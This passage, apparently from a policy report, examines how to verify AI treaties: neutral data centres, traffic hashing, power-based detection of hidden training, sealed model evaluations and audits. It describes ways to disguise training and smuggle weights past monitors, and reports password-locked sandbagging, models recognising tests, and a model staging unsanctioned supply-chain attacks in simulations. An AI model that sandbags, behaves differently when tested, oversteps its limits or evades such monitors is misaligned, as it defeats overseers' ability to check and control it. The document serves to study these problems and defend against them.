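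| Zero-knowledge proof | The mathematics and the software | The statement that the prover proves | Thousands of times the original computation for inference | No, except for small related calculations |
| Mutually trusted cluster | Joint inspection, guards and the cluster's hardware | The answers; all files present if someone breaks in | About $3 million for 100 chips in the earlier example; the cost of security is unknown | Plausible for samples, if engineers can secure it |

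The methods can be combined. The cluster could use sealed processors, so that the data would stay encrypted even if a thief got past the guards. It could also use AFTUNE's division into blocks to check a frontier model piece by piece, without holding all the weights at once.

### The neutral data centre

Harack and colleagues expand the trusted cluster into a system for checking both training and inference. Under their ideal, "verifiable confidential computing", nobody else could see what the prover computed, but the prover could later show exactly what it did. They know of no existing system that achieves this, and propose an approximation that uses two kinds of site.

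One is the prover's own data centre, where inspectors from both sides examine the equipment, then install cameras, microphones, radar and motion sensors that can detect tampering without showing what the chips calculate. While the chips run, either their sealed processors or separate devices on the network produce hashes of the code, inputs and outputs. Both sides receive these hashes.

The other is a neutral data centre, probably in a third country, that both sides inspect and guard. The prover sends encrypted files to the centre, and its machines confirm that the files match the earlier hashes. They then run the verifier's checks, some of which may be secret, and report the results to both sides. Each side can examine the other's code in advance. If part of the code must stay hidden, the other side could run its own tests on that part to make sure that it does not leak secrets. Afterwards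 the machines delete the prover's data.

The parties could also lock a newly trained model with two keys, one from each side, until it passed the check. The prover could not use the model before then, so it would have a strong reason to cooperate quickly. However, the verifier could abuse this power by finding excuses not to release its key. A deadline for releasing the key might help, but it would also let an uncooperative prover wait for the deadline to pass.

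Under the pessimistic assumptions described earlier, developers may learn to train across many small sites, so the equipment has to work in small data centres too. Armies may also have to follow the rules without revealing where their machines are, so Harack and colleagues suggest putting some chips in shipping containers. Both sides would inspect a container before the army moved it to a secret place, and it would keep sending evidence that nobody had opened it. But a verifier could set off a small tremor or an electromagnetic pulse and work out the location from when the container's sensors registered it. Harack and colleagues regard the idea as highly speculative.

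The system has trouble with AI agents that use the internet. The data centre cannot reproduce a website's reply when it repeats the computation, and an agent could use the connection to bring in or send out hidden data. Harack and colleagues think this problem may be unsolvable. The gap is serious because companies increasingly sell models that search the web and operate other software. A treaty might have to exclude such uses, or check only what the model computed from recorded replies.

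Software may also be unable to settle a dispute. As a last resort, a few people could enter the neutral data centre, read the secret files and decide whether the prover had complied. They might then have to live apart from most of society for a time so they could not pass on what they had seen. Because the building would have no outside connection, one suggestion is to signal the verdict by raising a flag.

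Harack and colleagues' favourable rating of checks on data-centre computations assumes five years of serious effort, though they think "a few years" may be enough. The separate network devices might take only several months to design and install, partly because older factories could make them and both sides could watch production. New security functions inside AI chips would take several years to reach enough machines. The estimate would be too optimistic if governments started slowly or if the network devices slowed the chips too much.

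The neutral data centre is the least certain part of the plan. Builders could start at once, but Harack and colleagues know of no public solution to some of its security problems, and believe that no civilian AI data centre could withstand a serious attack by a capable state. The host country could also seize the building. Each side might therefore insist on being able to wipe or destroy the machines at any moment, but a side that expected to fail a check could use that power to stop the check. Using several neutral sites in different countries would make this tactic less useful, provided that the prover still had copies of the files and had to submit them again at another site.

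## Checking that a declared data centre runs nothing else

The verifier has to look for unrecorded work, because a prover can hand over only true records and still leave out a training run. Suppose a state declares ten data centres, each with 10,000 H100s that answer users' questions. If each site secretly used 30% of its chips to train the same model, together they would finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in a little over three months. Rerunning a sample of the declared queries would show nothing wrong, because the sites did produce the declared answers.

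Instruments can detect differences between training a model and serving its users. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate one step together, exchange results, wait for the slowest chip and start again, about once a second. The site's power use rises and falls with this cycle. A service for users handles many unrelated requests, so its power use is less regular. Training also fills the connections between chips with traffic and produces a new file of weights, which someone has to move out of the building to use elsewhere. Compute accounting may also show that the declared answers needed only part of the site's chip time, leaving the rest unaccounted for.

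### Six layers of checks

Baker and colleagues divide the verification of large-scale AI into four tasks: confirming that a site did the work it declared, that this work obeys the rules, that the site did nothing else, and that no secret sites exist. A violator can choose where to cheat, so the overall chance of detection is roughly the chance of detection in the weakest task.

They propose six layers of checks, based on earlier research and 18 expert interviews. Each layer could in principle cover all four tasks. The table shows what each could observe at a known site.

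| Layer | What it observes | Main weakness | Research still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions built into AI chips | The code and data on each chip, through signed logs | Flaws in the chip; an untrusted manufacturer | Software that recognises disguised models and data; ways to compare a finished chip with its published design; stronger security designs |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips, or in and out of the site | Traffic that bypasses the tap or that the verifier can't decrypt | A method for showing that traffic came only from declared work; suitable taps; mutually trusted clusters |
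| Physical sensors | Power use, heat and electromagnetic signals | Wide margins of error | Tests for falsified records; models of the time and power that declared work should take; tamper-proof enclosures |
| Whistleblower programmes | What staff choose to report | A small, loyal team | None on the main list |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions and slips | People who lie well | None on the main list |
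| National intelligence | Agents' reports, intercepted messages and hacked systems | Counterintelligence; evidence that other states can't check | None on the main list |

Baker and colleagues call the layers largely independent. A hidden flaw in a chip could disable the first layer without affecting a power meter on the cable outside, and encryption that stops a network tap from reading traffic would not hide the chip's power use. But some layers could fail together. Taps and sensors both need trusted computers to analyse their data, and whistleblowing and interviews both fail if an operator confines the secret to a few loyal people. A cautious verifier might therefore count on three or four separate chances of detection rather than six.

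The layers that rely on people also make the technical ones harder to defeat, because tampering with chips or sensors takes staff who might reveal it. States could start using the human layers quickly, but Baker and colleagues expect operators to be able to get around the technical ones until researchers make substantial progress. Even then, taps and sensors may miss small violations, so they would suit the early years of an agreement better than later ones, when a dangerous model takes less compute.

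### Hashing everything that enters or leaves

One way to expose undeclared work is to detect its results when they leave the data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* describes a device for every data connection between an AI cluster and the outside world. The device hashes the traffic and sends only the hashes to the verifier, while the prover stores the traffic itself. As in Shavit's procedure, the verifier later picks a random sample, and a guarded facility reruns the work that the prover declared as its source to check whether the traffic matches.

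The designers avoid any processor that both sides have to trust, because either side might hide a function in it. Instead, they use optical splitters, which contain no electronics, to copy the light in the fibres. The prover receives a copy of everything sent to the verifier and can confirm that it consists only of correct hashes. The verifier can monitor the prover's parts of the device in the same way.

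An operator could also hide a message in ordinary network traffic, such as in fields that may contain any number. The device overwrites these fields with random numbers that both sides help generate, so neither can choose them. It also releases traffic on a fixed schedule, so that the timing carries less information.

For a site with 100,000 chips, the designers calculate that the prover would have to store at most about 1.3 million terabytes of traffic a year, and the verifier 200,000 terabytes of hashes. The prover's disks would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. Packaging the data more efficiently could reduce both storage requirements by several orders of magnitude.

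Nobody had built the device when its designers published their plan, so it has no measured detection or false alarm rate. They expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

The largest known gap is in the model's answers, because the check has to allow for the rounding differences described earlier. In the worst case, with 200,000 chips, this would let through 40 megabits of hidden data a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Software that gives exactly repeatable answers could close most of this gap. The designers cite DeepSeek, which has published such software for a frontier model and reports little loss of speed.

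The device also can't detect work whose results stay inside the cluster, or results that leave by a connection the inspectors missed. Taps between the chips would show the work itself, but Baker and colleagues note that the most complete taps would require manufacturers to redesign hardware that is proprietary or shares a package with the AI chip.

### The current drawn by one chip

A chip training a model draws power even if the results never leave the data centre. In April 2026, Ansari knew of no published study of how often a check based on power use would wrongly indicate training. Two studies from that autumn give first estimates.

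For *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a current sensor around the supply cable of one Nvidia H200, a successor to the H100, and took about 200,000 readings a second. The 62 recordings total 23.4 hours. In some, the chip was idle or ran a small language model as if serving users. In others, it did calculations unrelated to AI or trained the model, either openly or disguised in one of five ways.

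Kimpson fitted a statistical model only to recordings of the permitted work, so that anything else would stand out. The verifier therefore does not have to guess how a cheater might disguise training. In 2026 experiments that Kimpson summarises, Gargiulo and Kulp, and Rahman and Tajdari, instead used examples to teach programs to recognise training. Their programs were right 97–98% of the time, but detection fell to between 43% and 88% for some disguises they had not seen before.

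Kimpson's statistical model examined the current in windows of five seconds. It flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained training, including disguised training. It also flagged 0.6% of the windows in which the chip was generating answers and 0.1% of those in which it was idle. The monitor raised an alarm only when three of five successive windows were flagged, to avoid reacting to a single odd window. On the test day it caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

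That false alarm rate is less certain than it looks, because the chip was idle for all but about half an hour of the 8.8 hours. The monitor raised no false alarms while the chip was writing answers, but with so little data the true rate during that work could still be as high as six an hour. Even at one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, a site with 10,000 chips would have more than 1,100 an hour. A verifier could ignore isolated alarms and look for alarms on thousands of chips at once, as in a large training run, but Kimpson did not test groups of chips.

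The monitor also depends on good recordings of the permitted work. If the recordings leave out one kind of permitted work, the monitor may raise an alarm whenever the chip does it. In a test without recordings of an idle chip, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. Inspectors would soon notice false alarms like these. But faulty recordings can also make the monitor miss all hidden training without raising any alarm on permitted work, so inspectors can't treat a lack of alarms as proof that the monitor is working.

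Kimpson recommends that inspectors watch the reference recordings being made and spread them over several sessions. In a smaller test, a monitor using a reference from one session wrongly flagged 29% of the windows from other days. Inspectors should also occasionally give the monitor known samples of training to see whether it flags them. These samples need to resemble permitted work as closely as hidden training might, because a faulty monitor can still catch the obvious cases.

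An alarm shows only that the chip did something undeclared. The monitor sounded the alarm almost constantly while the chip did undeclared calculations unrelated to AI. This would be acceptable if the agreement required operators to declare all their work. However, a commercial site runs many models and changes them often, and Kimpson tested only one model, which had 168 million weights. Nobody knows how many recordings a real site would need.

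### The power use of a whole site

A single power meter for the whole site would be much easier to install than a sensor for every chip. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested this idea on simulated data in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. They based the simulated training on published measurements, but wrote their own model of the power used to serve users and did not check it against real measurements.

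The training cycle speeds up and slows down as chips overheat or connections become congested, so the verifier can't simply look for one fixed frequency. The researchers adapted a method that sonar operators use to follow a faint, drifting tone. They divided five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames and measured how much each frequency stood out in each frame. They then gave every possible path through the frames a score of

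V = (1/N) × [Σ L(j) − Σ |k(j) − k(j−1)|]

where N is the number of frames, L(j) is how much the path's frequency stands out in frame j, and k(j) is the position of that frequency on a scale with steps of 1/16 of a cycle per second. The first sum rewards a path for following a strong signal, and the second penalises it for jumping between frequencies. A computer finds the path with the highest score. Training scores high because a smooth path can follow its cycle, while users' requests produce no steady cycle to follow.

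The researchers set the alarm threshold so that 1% of five-minute windows without a large training run would exceed it. At that threshold, the method detected at least 96% of the windows with undisguised training. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%.

A false alarm rate of 1% per window is too high for continuous use. A day has 288 five-minute windows, so each compliant site would cause about three false alarms a day. The researchers therefore combined the evidence from many windows. For each window they estimated p, the share of compliant windows that would score at least as high, and multiplied a running total by

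1/(2√p)

The total starts at 1. An unremarkable window, with p = 0.5, reduces it by about 30%, while a window with p = 0.0025 multiplies it by ten. The verifier raises an alarm only when the total passes 1,000. In 2,000 simulated days at compliant sites, there were three false alarms.

The researchers also tried eight ways of disguising training. Only extreme versions of one disguise hid most of the windows, and the strongest hid 73%. The test that combined a whole day's windows still caught 87% of 200 runs with that disguise, but it would probably never have caught about one run in eight, however long the verifier watched. In an experiment with a small model, training with the disguise needed 93% more compute to reach the same result.

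Real sites could be harder to monitor. Operators may install equipment that smooths a site's power use to help the electricity grid, and this can weaken the signal. The verifier might then need a second meter closer to the chips. Some lawful work, such as processing a large batch of requests at once, has its own regular cycle and could set off an alarm, as could training that is small enough to be legal.

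A simpler use of a meter is to check whether a site used more power than its declared work required. This check alone sets only a loose limit on hidden work, because the verifier doesn't know how efficiently the operator ran the declared work. The limit becomes much tighter if the verifier can repeat some of that work and measure the power it takes, according to an earlier analysis by the same researchers that Kimpson cites.

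### What a false alarm rate means for 1,000 sites

Suppose verifiers check 1,000 data centres once a day and wrongly flag 0.1% of compliant sites, the rate that Kimpson and colleagues aimed for in their daily test. Even if every site complies, the checks will produce about one false alarm a day, or 365 a year.

Now suppose one site hides training on 100 days of the year and the check catches it on 90 of them. Then only about one alarm in five is genuine. The verifier could reduce false alarms by running a second check on each flagged site, such as testing a sample of its hashed traffic. The table uses invented rates for this second check, which wrongly flags 1% of compliant cases and, like the first, catches 90% of hidden training.

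| When the verifier acts | False alarms a year | Days of hidden training caught, out of 100 | Share of alarms that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first check raises an alarm | 365 | 90 | 20% |
| Both checks do, and their errors are independent | 4 | 81 | 96% |
| Both checks do, but 10% of the first check's false alarms have a cause that also sets off the second | 40 | 81 | 67% |
| Either check does, and their errors are independent | About 4,000 | 99 | 2% |

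Requiring both checks to agree reduces false alarms about a hundredfold and misses only nine more days of hidden training. The verifier has many more chances to catch a run that lasts for weeks. But the benefit depends on the second check using different evidence. An unusual but lawful job could cause suspicious readings on both a chip's sensor and a meter for the whole site, so a second power measurement adds little confirmation. Hashed traffic and records of the site's work are better second checks.

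A single check's errors may also be correlated from day to day. Kimpson and colleagues warn that a real site's background activity could cause repeated false alarms for weeks. A verifier who treated each day's alarm as independent evidence would become increasingly confident in a false accusation.

A second check limited to flagged sites cannot catch training that the first check always misses, such as the one disguised run in eight that escaped the power test. The verifier could also apply the second check to some randomly chosen sites that raised no alarm. Governments could leave both checks to technical staff and send a formal request for clarification only when the second also found a problem. In the table's best case, they would send about four mistaken requests a year instead of one a day.

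### Functions inside the chip and devices outside it

Functions inside a chip could record its code and data directly, whereas outside devices have to infer what the chip is doing. Many chips already have secure boot, which lets them start only with approved firmware. Baker and colleagues suggest that this firmware could make the chip sign a certificate for every piece of work and prevent the owner from deleting or omitting certificates.

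This check is hard to trust because the evidence comes from the machine under suspicion. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in comparable security features made by Intel and its competitor AMD. Engineers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after manufacture, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. H100s already count the FLOP they perform, but Ansari considers these counts weak evidence when the owner is hostile, because Nvidia designed the counters for finding faults and software can access them.

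Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees fall between the two approaches. In the version Ansari describes, a separate processor shares a tamper-proof case with the AI chip and monitors all instructions and data going in or out. Engineers could use a well-examined public design for this processor without redesigning the AI chip. But if someone defeated the processor, the whole check would fail. Ansari also finds no published measurement of how much the processor would slow the AI chip.

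Designs that also block forbidden work would help against secret data centres, because locked chips would be useless there. But a rival that controlled the locks could use them to shut down another country's chips. One proposal that Ansari discusses would put about 10,000 small locks in each chip, using less than 1% of an H100's transistors. Having so many locks would make them hard to disable, which might reassure a verifier but would worry a government that feared such a shutdown.

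Baker and colleagues suggest a compromise in which chips would need regular permission to keep running, granted by a few of the prover's own chips, whose messages the verifier could monitor. The verifier would then know which chips were running but could not stop them. The prover would keep spare permission chips in secure places in case of sabotage.

Simple sensors avoid the problem, because a clamp around a cable can't switch anything off. But putting a sensor on every chip would require making and installing millions of them. Using one for each rack of servers would require far fewer, but the margins of error would be wider.

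| Device | Fitting it to existing sites | Protection against tampering | Fear of a foreign off-switch | What it could reveal beyond compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions inside the chip | Often requires new chips | Depends on the chip's design and manufacturer | High if the chip needs a rival's permission to run | Code, data and weights, if someone breaks the security |
| Flexible hardware-enabled guarantee | Possible for some versions; others need redesigned hardware | Sealed case; one critical processor | High if it can lock the chip; low if it only reports | Code and data that pass through it, if someone breaks in |
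| Hashing device | Possible at the site's outside connections | Each side monitors the other's parts | Moderate, since a fault could interrupt the site's traffic | Amount and timing of traffic; short pieces of text if each hash covers too little |
| Current sensor on each chip | Possible, but in very large numbers | Seals, inspections and trustworthy reference recordings | None | Possibly data from inside the chip |
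| Power meter for the site | Easiest | Seals and inspections | None | How busy the site is, its spare capacity and when large projects start |

### What the readings give away

The electric current sensor is the simplest device inside the building, but it could be among the most revealing. According to Harack and colleagues, someone can extract data from a chip at 1,000 readings a second, and Kimpson's sensor took about 200,000. A site meter that takes two readings a second avoids this danger, though it still shows how busy the site is.

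Hashes can leak information too. If a hash covers only one token of a model's answer in a predictable format, the verifier can hash all 200,000 or so possible tokens and see which one matches. The hashing device's designers calculate that a single specialised machine could recover meaningful passages of up to about seven tokens within a month. To make guessing impractical, they recommend putting at least ten tokens under each hash or hashing a hundred packets of data together.

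Both governments could limit the other leaks by analysing the readings behind an information barrier, like the one for warheads. The verifier could not then check the readings for signs that the monitor had stopped working. The barrier would therefore need regular tests with known training runs, and both sides would have to agree on those tests without revealing their timing to the operator.

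## Checking safety tests and deployed models

Many of the agreements that governments are most likely to sign would require developers to test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it, without limiting computation. Suppose the United States and China agree that no company may release a model that gives novices serious help in making biological weapons. China would then want to know whether an American company ran the agreed test, whether the result is genuine, and whether customers are using the model that the company tested.

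Scher and Thiergart set three conditions for such a check. The evaluators must have the right model, both sides' secrets must stay safe, and the test must be good enough to reveal the ability in question. They think the first two are nearly solved in theory for basic tests, apart from the doubts about chip security already mentioned, but expect the third to require long scientific work.

### From the questions to the deployed model

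A check on a single model could go through five steps:

1. The parties agree on the ability to test, the effort that testers may spend on bringing it out, and the result that counts as a pass. The verifier writes the questions and gives the developer only their hash, so it can't change them later.
2. The developer hands over a hash of the model's weights and of the code that runs it.
3. Each side confirms which program a sealed processor is running, then sends it the questions or the model in encrypted form.
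4. The processor runs the test and signs a statement containing the hashes and the result.
5. After release, the verifier compares the deployed model with the hash in the statement.

Google DeepMind announced a working demonstration of the sealed test in August 2026 (Isaac, Messing and Lum, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). It ran Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small Gemini model, on one sealed H100. AVERI, an American institute for AI auditing, tested the model with unpublished questions from the industry group MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own questions, written to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see the questions or the answers. An earlier trial,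 run in 2024 by Anthropic and the British government's AI institute, used only public material, so neither side risked exposing a secret.

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how the two sides could trust the machine. Anyone can rebuild most of its software from public code and compare the result with the fingerprint that the processor signs, so one honest outsider can expose a substitution. Each side can also hide parts of its own code if a program confirms that those parts use only approved functions, none of which can send data out of the machine.

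Whoever rents the machine can still switch it off, so an agreement would have to treat an unexplained shutdown as a failed test. The developer must also commit to one model before the test and report every attempt. Trask and colleagues cite a leading AI company that privately tested 27 versions of a model on a public ranking and published the best score. If a dangerous model had a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one of 27 such versions passed would be about 75%.

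### Whose hardware, and at what cost

Trask and colleagues say the secrets in such a test are safe unless the cloud company and the chipmaker work together to steal them. In the demonstration, Google owned both the model and the cloud, so the evaluators depended on other firms' chips to keep Google out of machines in its own buildings. Chinese evaluators would have to trust American chipmakers in the same way, which their government would probably refuse to do.

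The software around a sealed processor can fail too. Meta uses sealed processors to summarise WhatsApp messages without reading them. Trail of Bits audited the system and found 28 problems, eight of them serious enough that attackers might have got around the privacy protections. Its report, *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), describes how Meta fixed them, but both governments would need to examine a treaty system just as closely.

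Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, suggest running the same test on several makers' processors, so that each party can rely on the signature it trusts. This makes results harder to forge but secrets easier to steal, because a thief has to break only one of the processors. In an invented example, if three makers' processors each had an independent 5% chance of a fatal flaw, all three would be flawed in about one in 8,000 cases, but at least one would be flawed in 14% of cases. A mutually trusted cluster would avoid this trade-off if both sides could secure it.

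Schnabl and colleagues also built a prototype that includes the fifth step. It records the signed test result in a public log. When a customer later asks a question, a sealed processor loads the model, compares its hash with the one in the log and runs it only if they match. Each answer comes with a signed statement linking it to the tested model and its score. A foreign inspector could therefore pose as a customer and confirm which model had answered. Microsoft already sells a related service, which publishes the approved versions of the model, its software and its standing instructions, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026).

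The prototype used general-purpose processors, which are slow at this work. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, compared with $0.12 on an unsealed AI chip, and took about 110 times as long. Schnabl and colleagues think a version on sealed AI chips might cost as little as five times the normal price, while Trask and colleagues cite an overhead below 5% for a sealed H100. Either would be affordable for a test, but the cost of sealing every answer given to customers would have to be closer to the lower figure.

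Schnabl and colleagues also had to compress the model because memory was limited. The compressed version scored 51.4% on a test of general knowledge and the full version 58.9%, although a difference in settings also contributed to the gap. Their protocol lets a developer deploy the full model based on an audit of the compressed one. This would be a loophole in tests for dangerous abilities, because compression might lower a model's score from above the limit to just below it.

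### Updates and other copies

Requiring an exact match is too strict for ordinary software maintenance, because a minor correction changes a model's hash just as a new round of training does. Scher and Thiergart found in 2024 that developers often altered a model between outside testing and release. They suggest keeping a secure record of changes, which could show that the released model differs only slightly from the tested one.

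The AFTUNE system described earlier could supply part of that record by showing that the declared fine-tuning led from the tested model to the new one. But a small change can have large effects. Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that they had removed safeguards from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten examples for less than $0.20. A cautious agreement would therefore exempt only a short list of harmless types of change from retesting.

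If the deployed model doesn't run in a sealed processor, evaluators can repeat the test as ordinary customers and compare the scores. But Jin and colleagues point out that testing a model's behaviour can't confirm that it is the expected version. A developer that recognised the evaluators' accounts could also send their questions to the tested model and other customers' questions to a different one.

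These comparisons don't cover a copy that the verifier doesn't know about. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping the weights in one closely guarded data centre, so that inspectors can find every running copy. Intelligence agencies could also look for signs that a country was using much better AI than it had submitted for testing. They might see a sudden advance in its economy or armed forces, but AI used for research or hacking would be much easier to hide.

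### A genuine result and a safe model

A model could still be dangerous even if all five steps worked perfectly. The signature proves that a specific model gave certain answers to certain questions, but not that those questions were the right ones for testing its safety.

Some dangerous behaviour appears only while a model is working on another task. In September 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations, tampering with software that other systems relied on. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that this happened in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Asking either model what it knew about hacking would not have revealed this behaviour. Even the right test, if limited to ten runs, would have missed it in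 the earlier model about half the time.

Rarer faults take far more testing to find. If a model behaves dangerously in one conversation out of 100,000, testers need about 300,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing this at least once. At that rate, a service with a billion conversations a day would produce 10,000 dangerous ones.

Test questions can also lose their value if they leak into training data. Trask and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found strong evidence of such leaks for about half of 31 models, and a 2026 study in which leaked questions inflated scores more for larger models. Sealed tests address this problem well if the questions were secret to begin with.

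A safety test can mislead inspectors if a model recognises it and behaves differently than it would in real use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to tell tests from real conversations in 1,000 examples. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. Recognising a test removes one obstacle to behaving differently in it, but does not mean that a model will do so.

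A dishonest developer could deliberately make a model behave differently in testing than after release. In 2024 work cited by Scher and Thiergart, van der Weij and colleagues trained models to hide chosen abilities unless the user gave a password. Such a model would pass a sealed test, and its hash would still match after release, because people with the password could unlock the hidden abilities without changing the weights.

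Fine-tuning partly addresses the problem of hidden abilities. Greenblatt and colleagues found in 2024 that fine-tuning a password-protected model on a few good examples was often enough to bring out the hidden ability. To do this, evaluators would need permission to retrain the model during the test, which makes it harder to agree in advance on what code may run and what they may learn. Scher and Thiergart think that inspectors in a mutually trusted data centre might handle such open-ended work better than a sealed processor. They also warn that, for sufficiently advanced AI, it may be impossible to prove that a test has brought out a model's full abilities.

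A company can also make a model more dangerous after the test without changing its weights, by connecting it to new tools, giving it different instructions or removing the filters that block harmful requests. The British test of Astra was run with OpenAI's filters for hacking requests switched off, although they are normally on in public use. For a test result to be very informative about a product, the commitment has to cover the filters, instructions and tools as well as the weights.

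### What national auditors could supply

An international scheme would not have to test every model itself if it could use the work of national auditors. The United States began to create a role for such auditors on 29 September 2026, when Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord. Each company promised internal controls on its models, a team to make sure the controls work, an outside auditor, and a board committee to receive the reports. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* notes that some companies had already taken some of these steps, and quotes critics who found the wording vague.

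At a meeting with officials on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire the auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*). They also promised to announce "a roadmap and timeline" for introducing controls that keep models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways, according to the White House, as quoted by the Russian state outlet Sputnik (*US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027*, 2026). The controls themselves may therefore come later than the announcement.

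Under the accord, auditors check whether the controls "are operating as intended", according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). This is a narrower test than whether the model is safe. A filter that the company designed to catch half of all dangerous requests would pass if it caught half. The auditors report to the company's own board, and the accord's four steps don't require anyone to show the findings to the public or another government.

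A foreign government would also need to know what the auditors left out. Ten consultants from NCC Group (2025) spent 100 working days examining Google's Private AI Compute, a service that processes users' data in protected machines. They covered the overall design and much of the software, but their scope excluded the confidential computing platform and the phone apps. Someone told only that an independent firm had audited the service might assume the audit covered those too.

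A favourable audit report is less reassuring the more often the auditor passes companies that should fail. Suppose China thinks there is a 50% chance that a company's controls meet an agreed standard, and the auditor passes 95% of companies that meet it. If the auditor also passes half of those that don't, a pass raises China's estimate only to 66%. If it passes just 10% of them, the estimate rises to 90%. In both cases, a failure would lower the estimate to below 10%. Auditors who depend on the company for their fees have a reason to be lenient. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) discusses alternatives to that arrangement, as well as graded levels of assurance.

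| Evidence that reaches a foreign government | What it could reasonably infer | What it still would not know |
|---|---|---|
| The company has hired an auditor | Someone outside may examine its controls | What the auditor can see or has found |
| A favourable summary of the audit | The controls probably worked as designed during the audit | Whether the design was adequate; what the auditor left out |
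| The full report, with its scope and methods | Which risks and systems the auditor examined | Whether the company hid a model or the auditor was lenient |
| A signed result from a test the government helped write | A particular model gave that result | How the model behaves outside the test |
| Signed answers from the deployed model | Those answers came from the tested model | What other copies are doing |

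Government institutes could supply stronger evidence than company auditors, since they can test models themselves. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release (RTTNews, *U.S. Government Steps Up AI Oversight With New Testing Agreements*, 2026). Britain's institute works voluntarily with Anthropic and OpenAI on their safeguards, as it describes in *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. As of April 2026, the British government planned to use a July meeting of such institutes to publish its best practice for evaluating models (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026).

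The US government has been less open about its own methods. In August the White House declined to publish a model evaluation framework that it had reviewed with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others (Forlini, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026). Some secrecy is reasonable, because a published test is easier to cheat. But the Chinese government can't judge what it means for an American model to pass without knowing which abilities the test covered and how hard the testers tried to elicit them. The two governments could publish the categories, methods and pass marks while keeping the questions secret.

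The two governments could then let each other's institutes choose a few audited models at random and retest them with sealed questions of their own. Singapore's part in the Google demonstration is a small precedent, though the countries involved were friendly and the company consented. Retesting would show whether national auditors were too lenient, but only for models that companies had declared. The accord covers six American companies, so an equivalent scheme would also need Chinese developers and auditors. Both governments would have to decide whether it applied to models built for their armed forces.

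## Looking for undeclared data centres and research

A state could pass every check at its declared sites and still train a forbidden model in a building it never reported. Someone therefore has to search for what is missing from the declarations. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this search to be the first part of verification to fail as training dangerous models takes less compute.

### Three problems for a verifier

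Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that any place with enough computing capacity to break an agreement must be under control. A verifier must then keep chips in monitored sites from doing forbidden work, make sure new chips go only to monitored sites, and find existing chips that nobody declared. For each task, Koopmanschap and Barten ask how small a violation could become before the available methods stop working. They call this threshold the enforcement breaking point.

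They find no clear point at which lowering the threshold would make verification fail at monitored sites, because inspectors can watch each chip there individually. A lower threshold means more chips to watch, but each chip is no harder to check. New chips also stay traceable as long as few factories can make them. As a last resort, the parties can shut down a monitored site or halt chip production, but they can't shut down a data centre they haven't found.

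This comparison covers only what is technically possible. If a government refused to halt its chip factories, new chips would be much harder to control than Koopmanschap and Barten assume.

They also compared eight proposals for AI agreements or their verification. The table counts how many include at least one measure for each problem.

| Problem | Proposals with a measure | Most common measures |
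|---|---|---|
| Forbidden work at monitored sites | 8 | On-site inspectors (7); challenge inspections (6) |
| Uncontrolled new chips | 8 | Registry of chip locations (7); tracking of production (6) |
| Hidden capacity | 6 | Satellite images (6); aircraft, power monitoring and whistleblower protection (5 each) |

The two proposals with no measure against hidden capacity are one by Anthony Aguirre, which would ban training above 10^27 FLOP, and one by Al Ramiah and colleagues, which would ban it above 10^25 FLOP. The count shows only which measures a proposal lists, not how well developed they are.

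### How much hardware researchers have already located

Researchers have located a substantial share of the world's AI hardware without any treaty. Koopmanschap and Barten write that Epoch AI has identified facilities housing 15% of 20.2 million frontier AI chips. That total actually measures computing power in H100-equivalents, so a chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two. The 15% predates the total and comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, which covered 13 American sites with about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents then in the world.

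By the end of March 2026 Epoch AI had located 5.2 million of the 20.2 million, or 26%, according to an analysis reposted as *Largest AI Data Center*. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the share at 46% on 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%.

Most of these sites were not secret. Researchers typically learned of them from company announcements, news reports or earlier databases, then studied satellite images and building permits. Most of the sites are also in the United States, so the 46% figure is weak evidence of how easily anyone could find a secret data centre in China.

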